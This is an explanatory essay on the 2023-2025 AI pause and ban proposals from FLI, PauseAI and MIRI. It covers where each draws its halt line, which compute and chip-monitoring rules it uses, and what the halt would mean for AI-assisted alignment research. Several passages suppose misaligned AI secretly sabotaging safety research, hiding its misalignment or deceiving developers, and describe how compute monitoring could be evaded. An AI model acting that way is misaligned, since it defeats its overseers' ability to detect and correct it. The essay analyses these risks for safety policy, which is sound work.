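# Where AI pause and prohibition proposals of 2023 to 2025 drew the line, and what each line means for AI-assisted alignment research

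## What a proposal to halt AI has to decide

A proposal to halt AI calls for developers to stop making AI systems more capable once they reach a stated point, called the halt line. The line can be a level of capability, an amount of computing or an event. Most proposals also include a lifting condition, which must be met before anyone may go past the line. Supporters mostly argue that capability is growing faster than anyone's ability to control it, and that a capable enough system outside human control could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.

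Between 2023 and 2025, five widely read documents called for such a halt or imagined one, and they did not all draw the line in the same place. The oldest is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Dated 22 March 2023, it asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A proposal dated 9 October 2024 from the campaign group PauseAI (2024) asks for a treaty that stops such training until developers know how to do it safely and under democratic control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, written for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict both AI training and AI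 research. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 and covered in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) imagines a company whose AI systems gradually take over its research, and in one ending the company slows down.

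*AI 2027* is a scenario that describes itself as an attempt at accurate prediction and "not a recommendation or exhortation." It can still be compared with the other four because, in its slowdown ending, a company stops at a particular point for a particular reason.

### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights, and a leading model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Developers set the weights by training the network on examples, not by hand. An algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network gets good at the task.

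*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by over 100 experts, divides training into two main stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. It takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and leaves the model with broad knowledge but little direction in how to use it. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour. They may show it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, such as the answer to a mathematics problem.

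Inference means running the finished model to answer a question, without changing its weights. It used to take relatively little computing and attract little interest. Developers now train models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and Bengio and colleagues report large gains in mathematics, coding and science from letting a model do more of this. The same weights can therefore perform better or worse depending on how much computing the user pays for.

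### Why people count training compute

Compute means computing power. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make it, usually counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs up to 2025 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. A person doing one operation per second would need over 200 million times the age of the universe to do that many.

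The main reason to count operations, when the worry is about what a model can do, is that compute can be known earlier than capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that governments often learn of a capability only after training or release, when somebody may already have misused or stolen the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, that a developer can estimate the total before building anything, and that whoever operates or monitors the data centre may be able to check the figure from outside.

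Compute also tracks capability reasonably well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single capability scale, finds that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Written out:

C = k · log₁₀(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, k is the capability added by a tenfold increase in compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Going from 10 units of compute to 100 adds about as much capability as going from 100 to 1,000. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that scale explains most of the performance of frontier models, and that its share rose over time from 77% to 88%. Better methods matter much more in small, efficient models. This is a problem for proposals to set a low compute limit, because small models would still be allowed.

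The b term is the main weakness of any limit in FLOP. It rises through algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate of two- to sixfold a year. If that held for three years, reaching the same capability would take between an eighth and roughly a two-hundredth of the original compute. The *Rosetta Stone* estimates vary even more, from no improvement to fiftyfold a year depending on the model family. So a fixed FLOP limit permits more capability over time, at a rate nobody knows well.

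Training FLOP also differ in how much capability they add. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that got extra training in step-by-step reasoning. A small amount of reasoning training greatly improved scores on science and mathematics tests, while the same compute used for more pre-training would have barely changed them. A count of training FLOP excludes inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four ways to get frontier capability while staying under a training limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference, which requires no further training.

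Training compute is still a decent early warning that a run may produce a powerful model, but it is a poor guide to what people can later do with that model.

### Alignment research, and AI's part in it

Because training produces the weights, a developer cannot write a goal directly into a model. A company can write rules and principles and train the model on them, but as Kokotajlo and colleagues observe, it cannot then look inside the model to confirm that the training worked. It can only judge by the model's behaviour. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned.

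Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. This shortage is the practical case for AI-assisted alignment research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work.

Some of that work is already routine. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* lists AI systems that grade other models' outputs during training, read experimental transcripts for signs that a model is only pretending to be aligned, and monitor chains of thought for cheating. AI also helps researchers interpret a model's internals by labeling what units in the network respond to. Alignment researchers use coding assistants too, since most experiments consist largely of code.

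Proposing new methods is the more ambitious part. In the study behind Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), copies of the company's model Claude came up with ideas, tested them and shared results with one another. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to faults such as deception and flattery. Both teams picked problems where a computer can score the results. People seem to contribute more where no such score exists. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), on the design of new benchmarks, finds that people are still pivotal in forming the ideas.

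Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call this the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, such as whether a proof is valid or code runs. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the result is any good. Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because its central question is whether a system will behave when it could do real damage, and nobody can safely test that. Researchers instead test weaker models or use artificial settings, then judge what the results mean for the real case. As Bowkis and colleagues picture it, AI systems at first do fairly open-ended experimental work while humans set the direction and make that judgement. Later, the AI systems also propose whole lines of research and assemble the safety assessment, and the humans become more like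 a funding body reading grant reports.

How far along that path research can go depends on how capable the AI is. A halt line fixes that.

### More help, more danger

An AI that can do the harder parts of alignment research also has other, potentially dangerous abilities. In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches a fictional model to write code and browse the web unaided also makes it a good hacker. If such a model is misaligned, every gain in skill increases the damage it could do and its chances of hiding the misalignment. Using it for alignment research adds another risk, because it could secretly sabotage the research meant to catch it.

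Bowkis and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that AI-assisted alignment research could go wrong even with no sabotage. Developers train research agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. Copies of one model share blind spots, so ten agreeing studies by such copies may be little stronger evidence than one. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but in alignment research the exposure might come when a company releases a misaligned system that everybody believed was safe. More capable agents also produce more elaborate work, which is harder to check, so their extra help is somewhat less useful than it looks.

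Forgoing AI help also slows alignment research. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up research that makes AI more capable and one in which it speeds up research that makes AI safe. If only the first loop runs, safety falls behind. An effective halt stops that loop, so capabilities no longer outpace human safety researchers, even though they work slowly on their own. How much they lose by working without strong AI therefore depends heavily on how long the halt lasts.

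Drawing the line at a lower level of AI capability reduces risk but gives up more help with safety work. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range in which AI systems can radically improve safety work but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. Better precautions would widen this range. Whether it exists is an open question that depends on which of those two abilities AI systems gain first. Carlsmith reads MIRI's leaders as doubting that AI labour can be both useful and safe before humans, perhaps biologically or technologically enhanced ones, have made radical progress on alignment themselves. The answer may also differ by task, because AI abilities are uneven. A model could be a superb programmer with poor scientific judgement, in which case the sweet spot might exist for running experiments but not for interpreting the results.

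### Four questions for any halt

Suppose two governments, alarmed by a new model called Heron, sign a one-sentence treaty that bans anyone from training a more powerful system until it is safe to do so. An official who had to enforce the treaty would have four questions.

The governments have to decide how to measure the limit. "More powerful" could mean trained with more compute, which inspectors can check before training, but compute becomes a less accurate measure of capability as methods improve. It could mean scoring higher on a set of tests, which is closer to the real concern, but a model can't be tested until it exists. Or the governments could drop the comparison with Heron and tie the halt to an event, such as discovering that a model has been deceiving its developers. The halt would then begin only after actual evidence of danger, and it would fail to begin if the model deceived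 its developers well enough to avoid detection.

A proposal to halt AI has to decide how capable the permitted systems can be. Suppose Heron writes good code and runs experiments on request, but has little sense of which experiments are worth running. Alignment researchers could then use it like a fast junior programmer for as long as the treaty lasts, but would have to do most of the thinking themselves. If the governments had waited for one more generation of models, the researchers might have had something closer to a colleague, but that system might also have been able to break into the inspectors' computers.

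A proposal to halt AI has to decide whether to stop training, use, research or all three. The Heron treaty mentions only training. Heron's owner may still run a million copies of it, or give each copy ten times the computing per problem, and get results nobody anticipated at the signing. Engineers elsewhere may also keep looking for cheaper training methods, which would help anyone who later wanted to break the treaty. The governments could forbid all of this, but a ban on using Heron would take it away from alignment researchers along with everyone else. A ban on research would need some way to separate work that makes models safer from work that makes them more capable, and some techniques, such as one that gets a model to follow instructions reliably, do both.

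A proposal has to decide what would end the halt. If the halt lasts "until it is safe", somebody has to judge when that is. A fixed date would end the halt whether or not anyone had learned anything. A scientific finding of safety would rest on the kind of fuzzy judgement that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, and researchers would have to reach it with whatever AI help the halt still allowed. A public vote would establish consent but not safety. The condition might also never be met, which would make the pause a permanent ban. PauseAI openly accepts this possibility. It says that the alignment problem may have no solution, and that in that case nobody should ever train such systems.

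## Using an existing model as the limit: the 2023 open letter and PauseAI

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for something very close to the Heron treaty, but with a real model, GPT-4, in Heron's place. The American company OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier.

People know roughly what GPT-4 can do because they have used it, so using it as the limit requires no theory about which future ability will be dangerous. The limit is also easy to state briefly. However, the phrase "more powerful" is a problem, as it is in the Heron treaty.

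### The open letter

In the letter, the institute called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key actors. If the labs couldn't arrange that quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, says that systems already on the market could stay in use and describes the developers affected as "a very small pool".

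The institute wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols would be strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would redirect their research towards making the best existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and aligned. Meanwhile, governments would set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund technical safety research.

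That is a lot to do in six months, and the Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQs that the governance work would take longer. It mainly hoped that competing companies would use the time to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, where scientists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules under which the work could continue. On this reading, the pause was meant to give companies time to negotiate, and any progress on alignment would have been an added benefit.

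The letter sets no clear condition for ending the pause. The pause is to last "at least six months", with no maximum and no test for whether development should resume after that. The closest the letter comes to a test is a general principle that powerful systems should be built only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. It doesn't specify who must be confident or how to settle disagreements.

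The institute also did not define "more powerful". It said in its FAQs that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no number. It would have struggled to give one, because OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's training compute nor its size. Only OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from the line, knew exactly where it lay. Elsewhere in the FAQs, the institute described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", but size is a different measure from training compute.

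By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, several researchers at Google's AI lab DeepMind, and two eminent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute's staff had consulted on the text. Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, also signed, but his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky did not. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the moratorium was better than nothing but far too little. He argued that the danger comes once AI becomes smarter than people, and that nobody can calculate in advance where the important thresholds are.

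It is fair to object that any line drawn at the current best model marks how far AI has got, which has no particular connection to where it becomes dangerous. Supporters can reply that if nobody knows where the danger begins, stopping early is the point. PauseAI takes roughly this view. Its *FAQ* says that current models are not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably won't be either, but that continued scaling will eventually produce one that is. Stopping early provides a safety margin but forgoes whatever the forbidden but harmless models would have contributed, including to alignment research.

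No lab announced a pause. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had yet to comment, while a spokesperson for Anthropic thought it helpful that people were starting to debate approaches to safety. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. The lab most affected may therefore have been doing what the letter asked for a while, though for its own reasons and in a way outsiders could not check. The Future of Life Institute had guessed that the labs would privately welcome a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to start one. Later reports support that guess fairly well. Fortune (2026) reported in July that labs wanted a government-backed way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*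 that by September major developers were backing a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow down.

### PauseAI's definition

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, a few weeks after the letter. The group kept GPT-4 as its reference point but replaced the six months with an open-ended pause, and it did try to define the line. In its text of 9 October 2024, PauseAI counts a general AI system as more powerful than GPT-4 if any one of these is true:

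- it has more than 10^12 parameters (a trillion; parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly its weights);
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its capabilities are likely to exceed GPT-4's.

A version dated 4 February 2025 keeps the parameter and compute limits but replaces the GPT-4 comparison with an expected score above 86% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from high-school physics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25%.

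Replacing "exceeds GPT-4" with an exam score would give inspectors a result they could agree on, but the score is a much narrower measure of capability. MMLU tests knowledge and some reasoning, but not whether a model can run experiments for a day without supervision, break into a computer or deceive its developers, abilities closer to what the campaigners fear.

#### GPT-4 is over the line

GPT-4 itself appears to exceed the limit named after it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model, twice the compute limit. OpenAI's technical report gives its MMLU score as 86.4%, slightly above the February limit. OpenAI has never confirmed the number of parameters, but a widely repeated leak put it at about 1.8 trillion, which would also exceed the parameter limit.

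PauseAI's October definition of systems more powerful than GPT-4 includes GPT-4 itself, probably because PauseAI rounded down. 10^25 is the nearest round number below the estimate, and 86% is GPT-4's exam score without its decimal. Since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, the discrepancy matters mostly for anyone who wants to train another model as good. The headline seems to allow this, but the definition forbids it unless the developer can guarantee safety.

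#### The limits disagree with one another

The three limits would be interchangeable if size, compute and exam scores always rose together. They don't. In December 2024, some weeks before the February text, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3. It has 671 billion parameters in total, but it uses only about 37 billion of them to process any given piece of text. A standard rule of thumb gives the training compute:

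F ≈ 6 × N × D

F is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters in use at a time, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

F ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

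This is a third of the compute limit and about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Yet DeepSeek reports that the model scored 87.1% on MMLU at the end of pre-training, higher than GPT-4. Both companies included five worked examples before each question.

By contrast, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is over the compute limit but under the exam limit. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, nearly four times the compute limit. DeepSeek gave the pre-trained version the same exam as its own model, and it scored 84.4%.

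| | Limit (February 2025) | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10^12 | about 1.8 × 10^12 (unconfirmed) | 6.7 × 10^11 | 4.1 × 10^11 |
| Training FLOP | 10^25 | about 2 × 10^25 (estimate) | about 3.3 × 10^24 | about 3.8 × 10^25 |
| MMLU score | 86% | 86.4% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

A model counts if it exceeds any one limit, so all three would have needed a guarantee of safety before training. But an inspector who checked only compute would have let DeepSeek-V3 through, and one who checked only the exam would have let Llama through, at least at first. Meta's further training brought the finished version of Llama to about 87%, so whether a model exceeds the exam limit can depend on when someone tests it.

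The capability limit is useful because algorithmic progress loosens any limit in FLOP but not a limit on the exam score. Exceeding either limit rules out a model, so the exam score increasingly determines which models are prohibited, and the compute limit increasingly applies only to models that the exam score would have ruled out anyway.

The exam score is also the hardest of the three to enforce. The limit applies to an expected score, so somebody has to forecast the score before training, and PauseAI does not specify who or how. The developer has the best information and an interest in guessing low. Developers normally want high exam scores, so regulators worry about inflated ones. Under this rule, a developer would benefit from a model that did worse on MMLU than it could have, and might get one just by leaving exam-like questions out of the training data.

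#### Later versions

PauseAI seems to have moved away from using GPT-4 as its reference point. In early 2026 its website proposed a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems", which means whichever systems are at the frontier at the time. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by two of the group's members, da Rui and Fournes, likewise describes its public demand as a treaty-based pause on advanced general-purpose AI. The German branch has moved further. Its 2026 entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, with technical thresholds to determine which systems need approval.

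This is understandable, because a limit tied to a 2023 model becomes more restrictive each year, and developers have long since trained much better models. If governments adopted the October text today, no company could train a new model even as good as many already in use unless it could guarantee safety. But a phrase like "the most powerful" is vague, as the open letter was, and an agency would still have to define it in numbers.

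### Smaller runs, narrow systems and the end of the pause

PauseAI also wants a second line, much lower than its main one. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have to approve every new training run above a certain model size. PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example. The agency would also have to approve deployments, after evaluations in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

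A model with a billion parameters is very small. OpenAI's GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and could barely stay on topic for a page, had 1.5 billion. University groups and hobbyists routinely train or adjust models above that size. The rule is compatible with the assurance in PauseAI's *FAQ* that almost all existing AI and most future AI would remain legal, but only in the strict sense that a legal model can still need a permit. The agency would have to review a great many applications, and the October text gives no criteria for deciding them.

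The approval rule has a stronger justification than the one the group gives. An inspector counting chips would miss a run that reached GPT-4's level through better methods. If the agency has to approve every run above a billion parameters, someone at least reviews the methods and forecasts the model's capability before training starts. Without a rule like this, a limit on expected capability would depend on developers reporting themselves.

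PauseAI exempts narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The October text restricts only general systems that are more powerful than GPT-4, so an agency would first decide whether a system was general and then apply the limits. In the February version, the limits define "general". Taken literally, that definition would include a weather model with more than 10^12 parameters, although the cancer example suggests that PauseAI doesn't intend this. A system for designing drugs would be harder to classify, because it might also read the scientific literature, write code and plan experiments, and it is hard to say at what point it stops being narrow.

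PauseAI would lift the pause only if AI development were both safe and under democratic control, but it describes the safety condition in several ways. In the October text, PauseAI would permit training if safety "can be guaranteed". In its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, development resumes once it is possible to build "provably safe AI". These standards differ because an aircraft maker, for example, can offer a strong guarantee without a mathematical proof, and a proof about an AI system would cover only the definition of "safe" used in the proof.

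Developers are far from meeting either standard now, and critics have doubted that anyone could. No amount of ordinary testing can rule out that a system is hiding its intentions. A participant in the 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that proof might not be possible for decades, perhaps centuries. PauseAI accepts that the pause could be permanent, so anyone who supports its proposal in the hope of a pause of a few years has no guarantee of one.

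PauseAI separately requires democratic control. It argues that a superintelligence would be too powerful for any single company or country to control, so even a company that had completely solved alignment and could prove its system safe would not be allowed to train it until suitable institutions existed. PauseAI does not define these institutions either.

### What alignment researchers could still do

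Both proposals let alignment researchers keep using existing models. Researchers could study GPT-4's internal mechanisms, try to provoke it into bad behaviour, measure how often it deceives people, and use it as a research assistant. Neither proposal limits inference, so a lab could run as many copies of a model, for as long, as it could afford. The Future of Life Institute wanted more of this work and wanted it publicly funded.

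Such a pause might be most useful for giving researchers time to study models before labs replace them. GPT-4 was about a week old when the letter came out, and hardly anybody outside OpenAI had studied it. Labs normally replace a model long before researchers have understood it, so a study of one generation's faults may be out of date when it appears.

OpenAI never released GPT-4's weights, so outsiders could send the model questions and read the answers but could not examine its internals. Neither proposal would require OpenAI to give them that access. A pause would therefore do more for researchers at the leading labs than for those at universities, unless governments added a rule about access.

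PauseAI's wording causes trouble for research that involves training. A lot of alignment research consists of training models a bit further, for example to make them more honest or to give them a deliberate flaw that other researchers then try to find. Any such run on a model above a billion parameters might count as a new training run and need the agency's approval. GPT-4 is already over the compute limit, so a lab that wanted to make it safer through further training could first have to guarantee that the result was safe. PauseAI presumably would not want this. An exemption for safety training would avoid it, but the agency would then have to tell safety work from capability work in each application.

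During a halt, the most capable AI assistant available to alignment researchers would be the best model that existed when the halt began. In March 2023 that was GPT-4, which was also the proposed limit. A halt with the same wording today would ban new models at GPT-4's level but could leave researchers with far more capable assistants that companies had already trained. PauseAI's proposal would also restrict which of those assistants researchers could keep, because it would allow deployment only of models without dangerous capabilities. A model good enough to do most of an alignment researcher's job may well fail that test.

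### Does safety research need stronger models?

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good, hosted a debate about pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) made the objection most directly relevant to alignment research.

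Belrose, who studies the internals of language models, argues that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so engineers have to observe its behaviour, correct it and check the result. A halt at GPT-4 would restrict this feedback process to models no more capable than GPT-4, which she thinks developers can already align fairly well. Users could trick GPT-4 into giving harmful answers, but she regards this as a lack of robustness rather than misalignment, just as a loyal employee can fall for a fraud. If she is right, a halt would leave researchers practising on a mostly solved problem, without access to the more capable models whose alignment is still unsolved.

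She also expects AI to help with alignment research. If capability grows gradually, each system will be only a little stronger than the last, and researchers can use well-tested models from one generation to help align the next. A halt at GPT-4 would stop this process almost as soon as it started. She doubts that governments could freeze capabilities while alignment research continues, because training chatbots on human ratings of their answers made them both more useful and better behaved.

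Belrose's historical evidence is the period before 2020, which she treats as a sort of natural pause. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose models to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. She thinks most of this work came to nothing, and notes that MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has said its own efforts failed. She predicts that a pause would stall progress in the same way, and that plausible mistakes would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

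The comparison with the period before 2020 is the weakest part of her argument. She says researchers then lacked anything like a general intelligence to experiment on. Under the letter or PauseAI's proposal, they could run as many experiments on GPT-4 as they liked. They might still learn less from each experiment after some years with the same models, but that is a much milder claim than saying they would return to pure theory.

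How well aligned GPT-4 is matters more, and good behaviour cannot settle it. A model could behave well because it has the goals its developers intended, or because good behaviour is rewarded. Belrose argues that training should remove a secret plan, because training adjusts every weight directly and tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, while a secret plan adds complexity without improving the model's ratings. This argument depends on the honest solution being the simpler one. If two sets of motives lead to the same answers throughout training, they earn the same reward, and only a vague tendency towards simplicity separates them. That tendency might be enough, but it seems a weak basis for calling the problem mostly solved.

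Belrose's main argument, about feedback, is a good one. It is hard to see how anybody could learn to control a much more capable system purely by studying a less capable one, and some faults may not appear in models as weak as GPT-4. A sceptic will ask whether stronger models fail in ways that people can notice and survive. Belrose agrees that this is what matters. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability, and quotes Yudkowsky's view that the lethal part is having to succeed on "the first sufficiently-critical try". She expects progress to be gradual enough that no single attempt is critical. Somebody who expects a jump will think that each stronger model gives researchers a bit more evidence but also brings the critical attempt closer, and that the evidence may not be worth that risk.

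Her other objections concern how governments would carry out a pause in practice. She expects companies to exploit the definition, for instance by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that use them more efficiently. DeepSeek-V3 roughly fits this description, though PauseAI's capability limit would cover it. She also expects safety research to need government approval and to slow down as a result, much as drug regulation slows medical research. PauseAI's billion-parameter rule would have that effect.

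She also expects better hardware to accumulate during the pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If that rate continued, computing power per dollar would grow by a factor of 2^(t/2.5) in t years, or 16 in ten years and 256 in twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train far larger models, and the result might be the kind of sudden jump she fears. Lifting the pause in stages would help, but she doubts that politics would produce an orderly schedule.

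In its October text, from a year later, PauseAI addresses the hardware problem by suggesting that governments consider limits on chip design and manufacturing, and on the publication of more efficient training methods. These limits would reduce the build-up, but they would also turn a pause on a few enormous training runs into a restriction on the semiconductor industry and on what computer scientists may publish. It would be much harder to persuade a government to adopt that.

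Much of the argument in the comments under the essay was about politics. Some commenters defended a national pause as a stop-gap until stronger international regulation arrived. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stop-gap does nothing to bring about an international agreement, and that its defenders also had to consider what happens if there never is one. PauseAI concedes that if only one country pauses, the first AI to match humans generally may come from a developer who refuses to cooperate, which the group calls a likely bad outcome. It therefore proposes a global treaty. Belrose would oppose that too, because she thinks the global authority needed to enforce it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

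Her point about feedback is a much weaker objection to the open letter than to PauseAI's proposal. A six-month pause at GPT-4's level would have delayed researchers' access to better models only briefly, and the Future of Life Institute could accept everything she writes about feedback and still want the companies to stop and talk. PauseAI's halt lasts until somebody can show that more powerful systems are safe. If showing this requires experiments on more powerful systems, the halt forbids the research needed to end it. The October text makes no exception for a few closely guarded research models. Such an exception might solve the problem, but it would mean building some of the systems that the halt is supposed to prevent.

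## Limiting training compute: the thresholds in MIRI's draft agreement

PauseAI based its compute limit of 10^25 FLOP on GPT-4. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 sets a lower limit, 10^24 FLOP, and does not tie it to a particular model. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, would have preferred to limit capability, but they chose to limit training operations because the number can be known before training. Much of the draft is about how inspectors would count these operations.

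Proposals to limit the compute anyone may use to train an AI system go back at least to Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which called for a cap that governments would lower as training methods improved. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* provides treaty language for a cap but leaves the number to negotiators. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues specifies numbers, and the main doubt about it is how long any such number would stay useful.

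### What a developer may train

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The draft calls 10^22 FLOP the Monitored Threshold and 10^24 FLOP the Strict Threshold. If a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is between the two, its government first reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body, which administers the agreement. The government also provides all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors from both countries must then approve the run in writing. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of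 the partly trained model and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

This is stricter than an earlier text on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article IV of that text, a training run could go ahead if the inspecting agency neither replied within 30 days nor asked for more time.

The two versions also differ in how exceptions are approved. Both allow exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agency's head considers safe, and an exception can permit a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP. The earlier text required a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, the governing body. The November draft lets the technical body grant exceptions, but any council member can veto them. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either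 could block an exception.

Alignment researchers who needed a bigger model could apply for an exemption, presumably for a safety evaluation. But the draft does not make clear whether training a more capable model in order to study it would qualify, since that is different from evaluating an existing one.

### Sixteen chips

To enforce a limit on operations, inspectors have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing capacity in H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any cluster with more than 16 H100s' worth of capacity would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter, and governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

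The number 16 fits the training limits. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, and a well-run training job might use half of that capacity:

16 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed, the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could train up to the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

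One critic of the draft thought the threshold of 16 H100s was a bit too low and suggested about 64. The critic calculated that 16 H100s would take nearly 2,000 years to match the largest training runs, which have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's team replied that they want to enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26, and that this largely explains the disagreement.

The limit of 16 may be too high. If fifty clusters of 16 could share a training run without losing efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but inspectors would have to notice that the clusters were working together. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a co-author of the draft, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the limit of 16, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious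 traffic. Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might evade the traffic monitoring.

Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they think the search may become quite difficult below 100. When Scher presented *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* in August 2025, the cluster limit was eight H100s. The November draft raised it to 16 but noted that officials might have to return to eight.

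Once the chips are in monitored facilities, inspectors have to determine whether the chips are training a model or only running one. Scher describes a method that uses slow connections between groups of chips, which would cripple training but barely affect inference. In a large training run, each group processes part of the data, and the groups repeatedly exchange the resulting adjustments to the weights. Groups that only answer users' questions have little to exchange. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the work an owner had declared and compare the results.

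Both methods are at an early stage, and better techniques for training over slow connections would undermine the first. If inspectors cannot be sure enough, the draft requires owners to switch the chips off.

### Existing models stay in use

The draft agreement lets anyone keep using models that predate it, regardless of training compute. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these, so governments could not realistically stop people from running them. Owners may also train older models further using up to 10^23 FLOP, but they need approval above 10^22 FLOP.

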